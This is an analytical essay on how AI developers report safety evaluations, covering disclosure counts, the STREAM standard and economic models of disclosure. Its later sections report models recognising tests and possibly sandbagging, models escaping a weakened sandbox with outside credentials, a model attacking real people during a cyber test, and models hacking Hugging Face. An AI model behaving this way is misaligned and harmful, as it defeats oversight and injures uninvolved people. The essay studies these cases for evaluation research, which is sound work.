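Chinese developers release a large share of the world's open models. In October 2026, the California research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of their safety disclosures. The Indian Express reports that the count covered 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Only 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine (about 1% of the total) had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure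 of any kind for 813 models.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that a release counted only if the company had published a number or a substantive finding on a topic such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety did not count. This strict definition presumably accounts for the 13 releases that fall between the 31 and the 813.

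SemiAnalysis also did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions, which has a large effect on the percentage. Suppose that Larch, the invented company from earlier, sells its chatbot in five sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest. Larch would score 20%, but it would score 100% if it sold only the largest, even though readers would know just as much about that model. The rule is reasonable, because a smaller version may behave differently and most of its users will never see a test of it. But readers can't use the percentages to rank companies that name and divide their models differently, as SemiAnalysis warned.

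The sample also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when few companies anywhere published such results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% doesn't measure how far behind the Chinese companies are. These limitations do less to explain another of its findings, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

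### Child safety in image and video generators

Image and video generators can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). US hotlines received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, according to *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, chose 14 widely used generators from public leaderboards and read their model and system cards.

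Five of the 14 models, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card. Of the nine cards that existed, only those for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported any evaluation concerning children or abuse material. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 card covered explicit content in general. The other six, including those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, reported nothing in any of these categories.

Fourteen models are a small sample, and Kale and colleagues read only model and system cards, so they may have missed child-safety work that a company described elsewhere. But the Atlas also found gaps. Mamirov and colleagues scored the documentation of 50 models, with child-safety evaluation worth 4 points per model, and the documentation lost 116 of the 200 available points.

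The law partly explains why results are scarce. Generating such images is illegal in the United States even for a test, so some developers test related but legal requests and others avoid the subject. A detailed card could also help offenders find the generators with the weakest protection. A company can still state whether it removed abuse material from its training data, which Kale and colleagues want the law to require.

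### What can a missing result mean?

None of these counts can show that a company failed to test its model. Baptista's Reuters story, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, makes this point about the SemiAnalysis figures, and Kale and colleagues give the same warning about their audit.

Some test results are published without the model's name. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, describes tests by CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have identified high risks, but most of its reported results are anonymized, so customers can't use them to tell which models to avoid.

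In other cases the developer reports that it tests its models but not the results. Arab48 notes that DeepSeek has a public document stating that it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses. The document is evidence of testing, but outsiders can't tell from it how a given model did.

Information missing from a model card may be in another document. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the cards nor the license terms refer to it. That was the right choice for counting the policies that a person who downloads the model will see, but not for counting which companies have one.

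A company can remove much of this uncertainty by stating that it is withholding something. For 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". Amazon and Google acknowledged not disclosing about 30 each. These answers earn no points, but they are more useful than a blank, because the reader at least knows that the company considered the question. (They don't always reveal whether the information exists.)

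When a model card omits a subject, the accurate description is "no published result". The omission is still a defect, because customers and researchers can't rely on a test they have never seen.

### A complete card can be a poor one

Most of these studies measure completeness, meaning whether a document covers each subject on a list. Quality depends on whether the information is correct, specific and strong enough to support the conclusion. On a checklist, Larch would get the same tick for "biological risk evaluation" whether it published the score of 28 from its weak first test or the 55 from its stronger one.

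A company can earn the point for risk evaluation with little detail. IBM's answer, which Wan and colleagues reproduce, consists of scores between 0.81 and 0.87 in seven categories, such as violence and deception. Anthropic also earned the point, with a long system card that described its tests and some alarming results. IBM's overall score of 95 and Anthropic's 46 measure how many of the 100 questions each company answered, so they don't show that IBM's safety evidence is twice as good or that its model is safer.

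The choice of questions can reverse a ranking. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best companies in the Atlas, with about 80%, while Wan and colleagues put it in joint last place in the Index, with 14. The Atlas assessed Grok 4.1 and the Index assessed Grok 3, and xAI may have improved its documentation in between, but the lists of questions also differ. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, and the documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on those subjects. The Index gives much more weight to training data, computation and the uses of the model, and xAI disclosed almost nothing about them.

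The scoring methods differ as well. In the Atlas, a program searches the web for each subject and three language models vote on whether the coverage is detailed, superficial or absent. This costs less than $3 for all 50 models. But when Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent for part of their search, it found many things that people had missed and also returned passages that only looked relevant. They had people check every item. Without such a check, a page that discusses deception at length could earn credit for a test of deception that nobody ran. The Atlas also describes 23 subsections in its text but lists 36 in its table of scores.

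A few of the Index's indicators come closer to measuring quality. One requires a company to release the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk evaluation. Of the four companies that published such an evaluation at release, only IBM met this requirement.

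## Do the reported tests support the safety conclusions?

A score in a system card is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have scored differently. Readers need detailed information about the test to judge this, and developers often leave it out.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what reports should include about benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. The eight researchers behind it, from groups including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it.

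| Group | Criteria | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would be worrying, and what a question looks like |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, and who or what marks the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, with what safeguards, prompts and tools |
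| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their margin of error, and the effect of changing the conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did, or what else to compare the score with |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded and what would have changed its mind |

### Why a reader needs each group

Under threat relevance, a developer has to explain which scores would be reassuring and which would be worrying. Many tests give strong evidence in only one direction. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Picking an answer from a list is easier than doing the experiment, so a model that scores below 60% is probably not much help in a laboratory. A score above 60% is much weaker evidence that the model would help, because it can know the answers and still fail to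 guide a beginner through the work. The developer should also state whether it set these ranges before it saw the results, since ranges set afterwards could be chosen to make a worrying score look reassuring.

How a test is built and graded affects what its score means. Larch's first score of 28 out of 100 would be little better than chance if every question had four options, since guessing alone would produce about 25. If the questions require written answers, developers sometimes use another AI model to grade them. Researchers have found that automated graders recognize models from their own family and grade them more generously. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this would make the model look more dangerous than it is. STREAM's criteria therefore include whether the developer compared the grader with human experts and how often they agreed.

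The elicitation criteria cover everything that accounts for the difference between Larch's scores of 28 and 55, including the search engine and the ten attempts. Removing a model's refusals doesn't always raise its score. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI card in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training to remove refusals had damaged the other version's skills. Ideally, a developer would test both versions.

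The average and best scores are usually the most informative measures of the model's performance, since a single accurate recipe may be enough to do harm. STREAM also asks for details of the human baseline, including who the experts were, how much time they had and what motivated them. In its example text, experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. If virologists are tired or underpaid, their low scores can make a mediocre model look expert and exaggerate the danger.

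Under interpretation, the developer explains how the scores relate to its decision. It states what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how the model might improve over the next three to six months, and whether there were any notable disagreements. It also discloses how long staff had to consider the results before release, because a team that gets its results the day before launch has little chance of stopping it.

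STREAM grades only how tests are reported, so a report could earn full marks while describing a useless test, as long as readers could see that the test was useless. Developers get no credit for facts that appear only in another document, such as the paper that introduced the benchmark. They may leave out hazardous details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include its statement in the report.

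### Three reports from 2025

Three members of the STREAM team then applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available.

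Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria rather than 28, presumably because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated ones. Sixteen of the 23 were at least partly met by some report for at least one test, and eight of those were fully met at least once. No report met the other seven.

The score of 16 out of 23 combines the best parts of all three reports, so it is higher than any single report's score. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, and 8 of 22 for another test. The Opus 4 report reached at most 11 of 23, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

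None of the reports gives an example question, fully describes the elicitation, or states concretely what results would have overturned the conclusion. The Opus 4 report includes a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". Without an example, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Reed and colleagues think a company could print one question with the pathogen's name blacked out, at little risk to security or to the test.

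The most serious gap is the missing statement of which results would count against safety, because without it a company can describe almost any scores as consistent with safety. OpenAI had internal "indicative thresholds" for this purpose. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how it would combine the results into an overall judgment. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may want to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only that it publish an indicative list of such results in advance, which it could revise if it learned something new.

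Two of the three analysts scored most of the tests separately, then settled their differences with the third's help. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. But three reports are a small sample, the scoring takes judgment, and the analysts had helped write the standard. Their overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

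### A virology test that hid an improvement

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop, measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the single correct answer from a list. On this version, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader of OpenAI's report would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

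SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which is much harder because the model has to identify every correct answer on the list. On this version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Both models' scores may have reached the ceiling on the easier version. When only one answer is correct, a model can often find it by ruling out the others, and both models may already have solved nearly every question they could solve this way. The ceiling can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key has errors.

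The harder version also magnifies small differences. Suppose each question lists five statements, and a model gets credit only if it judges all five correctly. If its judgments are independent, a model that judges 81% of statements correctly will get 0.81⁵, or about 35%, of the questions right. A model that judges 85% correctly will get 0.85⁵, or about 44%, right. I chose 81% and 85% to reproduce the real scores, but they show how a four-point improvement on single statements can become a nine-point improvement on the test.

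The comparison has limits. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. The report did name the format. OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. For another test, ProtocolQA, OpenAI clearly explained that it had replaced multiple choice with written answers.

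### The missing experts

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for six tests and compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on each, but readers can't tell from that whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three.

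One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts because they took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. The other five don't have this problem. Low scores on multiple-choice tests could have shown that Gemini lacked the knowledge to help with a weapon, but it scored near or above the experts, so Google's conclusion had to rest on something else.

### Results without a conclusion

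Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made a broader version of this criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published strong results and then declared their models safe enough without connecting the two.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, meaning they had not yet crossed its threshold. On one of the four biology tests it reported, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was reaching its limit, and on the other three o3 matched or beat the experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold rather than above it.

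Google concluded that Gemini did not "consistently or completely" help with the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. This may well have been true, because answering questions is easier than growing a virus. Google also mentioned open-ended attack testing, but the only results it shared were the six multiple-choice scores. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which had stronger safeguards, but a model less capable than Opus 4 could still be dangerous.

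The cyberattack sections had similar gaps. Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, and Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of them. Google's scores were low enough to support its conclusion, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged, but Google did not state what score it would have considered worrying.

Nobody replied as a representative of the three companies in the comments under Stein-Perlman's post, but one commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds. The commenter argued that current tests don't require long memory or learning on the job, so a model may beat experts on them and still be of little practical use. This is a reasonable explanation for a high score, but it weakens the tests as evidence in general. A company that discounts high scores for this reason has to show why lower scores are better evidence about danger.

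Stein-Perlman was also unsure how much the problem mattered, because the companies' test results might have little effect on their decisions. If so, better reporting would help outsiders judge a release but might not change the company's decision.

### How attempts and tools change a score

Stein-Perlman's other complaint was that the companies underestimated their models through weak elicitation.

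| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research skills | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind counted several attempts instead of one |
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic ran the first test and METR the second |
| One set of Meta's cyberattack tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers improved the elicitation |

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they show how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is. Anthropic cautioned that its scores on the AI research tasks were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous cyberattack skills, although Meta's tests had not shown this.

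DeepMind's score rose almost fivefold without any change to the model. The number of attempts matters so much because a model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten tries, if the attempts are independent. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve such a model easily. It later gave its models a single attempt on AI research tasks.

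Allowing several attempts is realistic only if the user can recognize a success. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but somebody trying to grow a virus may need weeks to find out that an answer was wrong. Larch's staff picked the best of ten answers with an answer key, which a criminal would not have. The score of 55 therefore probably overstates how much the chatbot would help a beginner, while the score of 28 understates it. Reporting both scores and explaining how Larch chose the answers would show readers the range.

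In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. To rule out a danger, a developer also has to argue that no realistic attacker would get much more out of the model than the developer's own staff did.

### Biology in the cards of late 2026

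Anthropic's cards from late 2026 avoid one of the problems that Stein-Perlman identified. Mythos 5.1 far outscored the experts on the virology test with images, and Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, rather than claiming that it is too weak to help a novice. The conclusion is now consistent with the high score, and the argument for release depends on the safeguards.

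The disputed conclusion concerns CB-2, the threshold for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of this threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. STREAM calls for this kind of frankness about uncertainty.

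In the September 22 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic explains its verdict by reporting that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This is more informative than the statement that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, because it identifies the deciding evidence. It also implies that a model without those weaknesses might cross the threshold, but Anthropic does not specify how much improvement would be enough.

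For the November card, Anthropic had teams of experts work with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. As Mowshowitz quotes the card, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

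An exercise like this resembles the threat much more closely than a multiple-choice test does. It also produces evidence that is harder to interpret. Participants can only guess what they would have managed without the model. A control group gives a firmer answer, and Anthropic used one in a virology trial for its April card on Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that card, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model working as an agent. (STREAM's first version doesn't fully cover studies with human participants, though many of its questions still apply.)

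The teams in the November exercise also reported significant problems with the software around the model. Anthropic disclosed this and added that the model's abilities were not necessarily to blame. That distinction is important for a safety conclusion because a determined team could fix the software. Part of the gap between Mythos 5.2 and CB-2 may therefore be a failure to elicit the model's full abilities.

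Readers still don't know what results would count against the safety conclusion, a problem Mowshowitz raised about the November card. If the next model's best report scores 5 out of 10 for feasibility, they won't know whether that is enough to change the conclusion. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among the company's policy changes, so "below CB-2" may not mean quite the same thing in June and November.

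### Anthropic's advice on safety tests

On November 13, 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for designing safety tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple choice or open-ended and how the options are ordered, can change the results. The virology test is an example.

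Much of the advice concerns whether a test measures the right thing. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals but fail a person in crisis who needed support. Anthropic wants developers to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it helps with harmful ones. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* also stresses the company's criticism of single-prompt tests, since a model may handle the first message well but respond unsafely by the fifth.

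Anthropic's priorities are to define the aim before testing, compare AI graders with human judgment, and report statistical uncertainty, all of which overlap with STREAM. They don't require a company to announce beforehand what result would stop or delay a launch, which is the information Mowshowitz could not find.

Safer testing can also make results less realistic. After incidents during its own tests, Anthropic paused many evaluations that gave models internet access. This was a sensible precaution, but attackers will have internet access, and a model may do worse without it. For example, Larch's chatbot needed a search engine to reach 55.

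### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. It could hide bad behavior or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging). Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers both possibilities in its August risk report. The company found that its models sometimes recognized evaluations and changed their behavior, and thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers believe.

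The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's own figure is much lower, but it measures something else. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examined transcripts of an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal state. A judge then found strong evidence in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on it, so this figure doesn't contradict the higher one.

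How much a model's suspicion of being tested distorts its behavior score depends on what it does when it suspects a test. Suppose that Larch's chatbot misbehaves in 1% of test runs and always behaves well when it suspects a test, so all the misbehavior comes from the other runs. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, its misbehavior rate in the others is 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. If it suspects one in 96% of runs, the rate is 1% ÷ 0.04, or 25%. These are worst cases, but they show that models with the same reported score could have very different rates of misbehavior when they don't suspect a test.

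Anthropic's sandbox test shows why the choice of figure matters. The company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the models could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. The newer model may just be better at recognizing the test.

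With the audit figures of 35% and 43%, the worst-case rates are about 32% for Mythos 5.1 and 5% for Mythos 5.2, which is still a large improvement. For suspicion alone to explain the fall, Mythos 5.2 would have had to suspect a test in about 90% of the scenarios, which is far above the audit's 43% but below UK AISI's 96%. Both figures come from other tests, so neither settles the question. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how often the model suspected a test in the sandbox scenarios and how it behaved when it did. The essay by cheema criticizes the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

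Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about the test itself. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found somewhat surprising. Perhaps they thought the warning in the test was part of a puzzle. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they didn't show how often the models misbehaved in real use.

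Dismissing bad behavior because the model thought nothing was real would be a mistake, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During one of UK AISI's cyberattack tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

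Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Good behavior from a model that believes this deserves less weight, because it may disappear when the model thinks the situation is real.

Anthropic's risk report relies only partly on behavior tests. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Of the four arguments for this claim, one relies on the alignment assessment, which test awareness weakens most. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and how Anthropic trained its current models. A reader can discount the argument from the alignment assessment and still weigh the other three, although some of the experience with earlier models presumably also comes from tests.

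Models' awareness of being tested may become harder to measure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If models write down less of their reasoning, testers who rely on it will find fewer remarks about being tested, and a model card could report a fall in awareness that never happened. Anthropic's method of reading the model's internal state avoids this problem, but readers have to trust the judge that interprets that state.

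## Why would a company publish bad news about its own model?

Anthropic reported in its September card that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. Few customers would have discovered this themselves, and California's disclosure law, which concerns catastrophic risk, hardly required Anthropic to report it. Economists have studied similar decisions by restaurants, food makers and companies that forecast their earnings. The simplest theory predicts that almost every seller will publish the truth, however bad, and later versions explain why many don't.

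### Unraveling

Suppose many developers each have one model, with a safety score from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly over that range. Every developer knows its own model's score and can prove it for free. Customers value a model at its score if the developer publishes it, and otherwise at the average of all the unpublished scores.

At first nobody publishes, so customers value every model at 50. A developer with a 70 loses 20 points by staying silent, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 50. Customers then realize that the silent models score between 0 and 50, and value them at 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing. Customers' estimate for the silent models falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a developer with a 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

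Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. If customers value a model at V when its company publishes nothing, every company whose model is worth more than V will publish. The remaining models are worth between 0 and V, and if their values are spread evenly, the average is V/2. The customers' valuation is correct only if V = V/2, so V must be 0.

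In theory, a developer whose model scores only 30 publishes that poor result because customers would otherwise assume something worse. This doesn't depend on developers being honest or on a law requiring disclosure.

### Two reasons to stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling can stop early if publishing reduces a developer's payoff. Suppose it takes away 10 points, through staff time, lawsuits or secrets that rivals pick up. Let t be the quality at which a developer is equally well off publishing or staying silent. It gets t − 10 if it publishes and the average quality of the models between 0 and t, which is t/2, if it stays silent. Setting t − 10 = t/2 gives t = 20.

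Developers whose models are worth less than 20 stay silent, and customers value those models at 10. A developer with a model worth 15 would keep only 5 after the cost of publishing, so it does better by staying silent and getting 10. The cutoff is always twice the cost of publishing, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

Ronald Dye found another obstacle in 1985. Publishing is free again, but some developers have no evidence to show, perhaps because they never ran the tests, and they can't prove that they have none. Take 200 developers, of whom 100 have no evidence. Those 100 are all silent, and their models average 50. Of the 100 with evidence, the ones below the cutoff t stay silent. There are t of them, and they average t/2. The average for all silent models is therefore

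(100 × 50 + t × t/2) ÷ (100 + t).

A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal t. That gives t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and t is about 41.4. Developers with worse evidence than that stay silent, and customers can't tell them apart from those with no evidence. About 141 of the 200 developers are silent, but only about 41 of them are withholding evidence, so customers can't fairly assume the worst about a silent developer.

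If only 20 of the 200 lacked evidence, the cutoff would fall to about 24. A rule that made every developer run the tests would therefore lead more of them to publish, even if it didn't require them to publish.

### Do safety reports fit the theory?

Unraveling happens only if readers can verify a result, notice when one is missing, and care enough to pay for a better one. Readers usually can't verify the results in a system card, and SB 53's ban on false statements helps only with some claims about catastrophic risk.

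An embarrassing score is more believable than a flattering one because a company has little reason to invent it. Including some bad news in a card may also make the good news more credible. This gives developers a reason, separate from unraveling, to publish a few poor results.

Readers notice a missing model card much more easily than a missing result. Journalists and researchers ask where the card is when a company releases a major model without one, but hardly anyone can tell when a 300-page card omits one test. Companies may therefore face strong pressure to publish a card but little pressure to include any particular result.

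A developer also loses nothing by staying silent if its customers don't care about safety. In the example with a cost of 10 points, suppose customers pay only half as much for each point of safety. The cost is then equivalent to 20 points, so the cutoff rises from 20 to 40. If they pay a fifth as much, nobody publishes. Business customers probably care about safety more than most, which fits the higher average scores of companies that supply them in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

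Dye's disclosure model fits the industry well in one respect. Most of the Chinese AI models that SemiAnalysis counted had no safety disclosure, and readers can't tell which developers ran no tests and which withheld results they disliked. But Dye's model treats the available evidence as fixed, whereas a developer decides which tests to run. If bad results invite lawsuits, the cheapest policy may be not to run tests that could produce them.

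### A market full of bad AI

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people's choice among AI systems depends on how much they know about them. They paid 330 participants to examine images for skin cancer, decide on loan applications and spot fake hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, a participant could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones about 15%.

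Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label that was true but incomplete. Every good system was labeled as highly accurate, but so were a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data made them unreliable in practice. A final group of 30 people also saw a label for data quality, so they could identify a good system with certainty.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a high accuracy label marks a good system | Average gain from accuracy labels, per ten rounds |
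|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 67% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 25% | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |

In an experiment where participants earned 30 coins for a correct answer, accuracy labels did not lead them to use AI more often, but did help them choose better systems. The benefit shrank as bad systems became more common, because a high label was then weaker evidence that a system was good. Similarly, a pass on an easy safety test gives customers little evidence that a model is safe if most dangerous models would pass too.

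Full disclosure worked much better. In the market with nine bad systems, it raised earnings by 91 coins per ten rounds compared with no disclosure. Those participants still handed over only 58% of their decisions, although a system that was right 90% of the time was always available and easy to identify.

The participants who saw only names overestimated the number of bad systems in markets where these were rare and underestimated it where they were common, and 30 rounds of feedback hardly helped. This matters because unraveling depends on customers thinking poorly of a silent seller, and these participants were too trusting in the market where bad systems were most common.

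This is only indirect evidence. The experimenters imposed the silence, so participants had no reason to wonder what a seller was hiding. Quality also meant accuracy rather than safety. Participants learned at once whether each answer was right, whereas a customer may never see a rare safety failure.

Research on other products also suggests that unraveling is usually incomplete. Erlei and colleagues cite studies of food labels in which makers of healthier products tended to disclose and others often did not, until mandatory labels exposed the difference. Public ratings of health-care providers influenced patients' choices but also led some providers to select patients by risk. An AI developer could similarly choose tests that its model is likely to pass.

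### How uncertain costs lead to bad news

Verrecchia's and Dye's models have a cutoff below which nobody publishes, so they can explain a missing card but not a card full of alarming results. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two models by letting the cost of publishing vary between companies in ways outsiders can't see. The cost includes anything that makes a company reluctant to publish, such as legal risk or the work of verifying a result. It can be negative if silence brings a penalty or publishing brings a benefit.

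Suppose, for example, that publishing takes 20 points from half of the developers and gives 20 points to the other half, and that customers can't tell which half a developer belongs to. Customers will then value a silent developer's model at 20. Developers who lose by publishing will publish only if their model scores above 40, since 40 minus 20 leaves the same 20 they would get by staying silent. Developers who gain always publish, because even a model that scores 0 ends up with 20. The silent models are therefore those in the first half that score between 0 and 40, and their average is 20, which matches the value customers give them.

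Customers in this market see very poor results from some companies and none from others. A model with a published score of 30 looks poor, but it is better than the average model with no published results. Customers who avoided companies that published bad news would often end up with a worse model.

Bertomeu and colleagues tested their theory on 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to forecast their earnings. Many published forecasts were below what analysts expected, which neither older model allows. Good news made publishing only slightly more likely. They estimate that companies whose earnings matched expectations had issued a forecast about 34% of the time, compared with about 38% for those whose earnings were one standard deviation higher. The estimates also imply that publishing was worthwhile for its own sake in about a third of cases.

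They also found that the cost of disclosure doesn't always stop unraveling. If very bad outcomes are common enough, customers discount silent companies so heavily that disclosure is worthwhile even when it is expensive. A silent AI developer could be hiding a catastrophe, but this result would apply only if customers treated a missing card as a possible disaster, and the participants in the market experiment were not nearly that suspicious.

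The evidence comes from earnings forecasts, which anyone can compare with actual earnings a year later, but safety results rarely get such a check. A theory based on unobservable costs can also explain almost any pattern after the fact, so it is most useful alongside independent evidence of what AI companies gain and lose by publishing.

### What a developer gains

A reputation for candor helps a company most when it later needs people to believe good news. By raising its own estimate of misalignment risk, Anthropic made its next reassuring estimate somewhat more credible. The benefit disappears if outsiders catch the company distorting the facts, so METR's finding that a public Anthropic report understated the pace of its AI development hurt Anthropic's reputation for candor.

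Candor may also help a company recruit. Skilled AI researchers can choose where to work, and some care about safety. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, early researchers took significant pay cuts to join a company that promised to remain a nonprofit. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neither example concerns a system card, but both suggest that a company can lose people it wants to keep if it neglects safety or appears to.

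Publishing bad news can also support a company's position on regulation, because an incident at one company is a good argument for a rule that would bind all its competitors. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in testing.

OpenAI had little chance of keeping that incident quiet anyway. Hugging Face published its own technical report, which state attorneys general drew on the following month in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). The letter also refers to a Reuters article based on unnamed sources. When a victim or an employee is likely to talk, the company can decide only whether to give its own account first.

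### Late and missing reports

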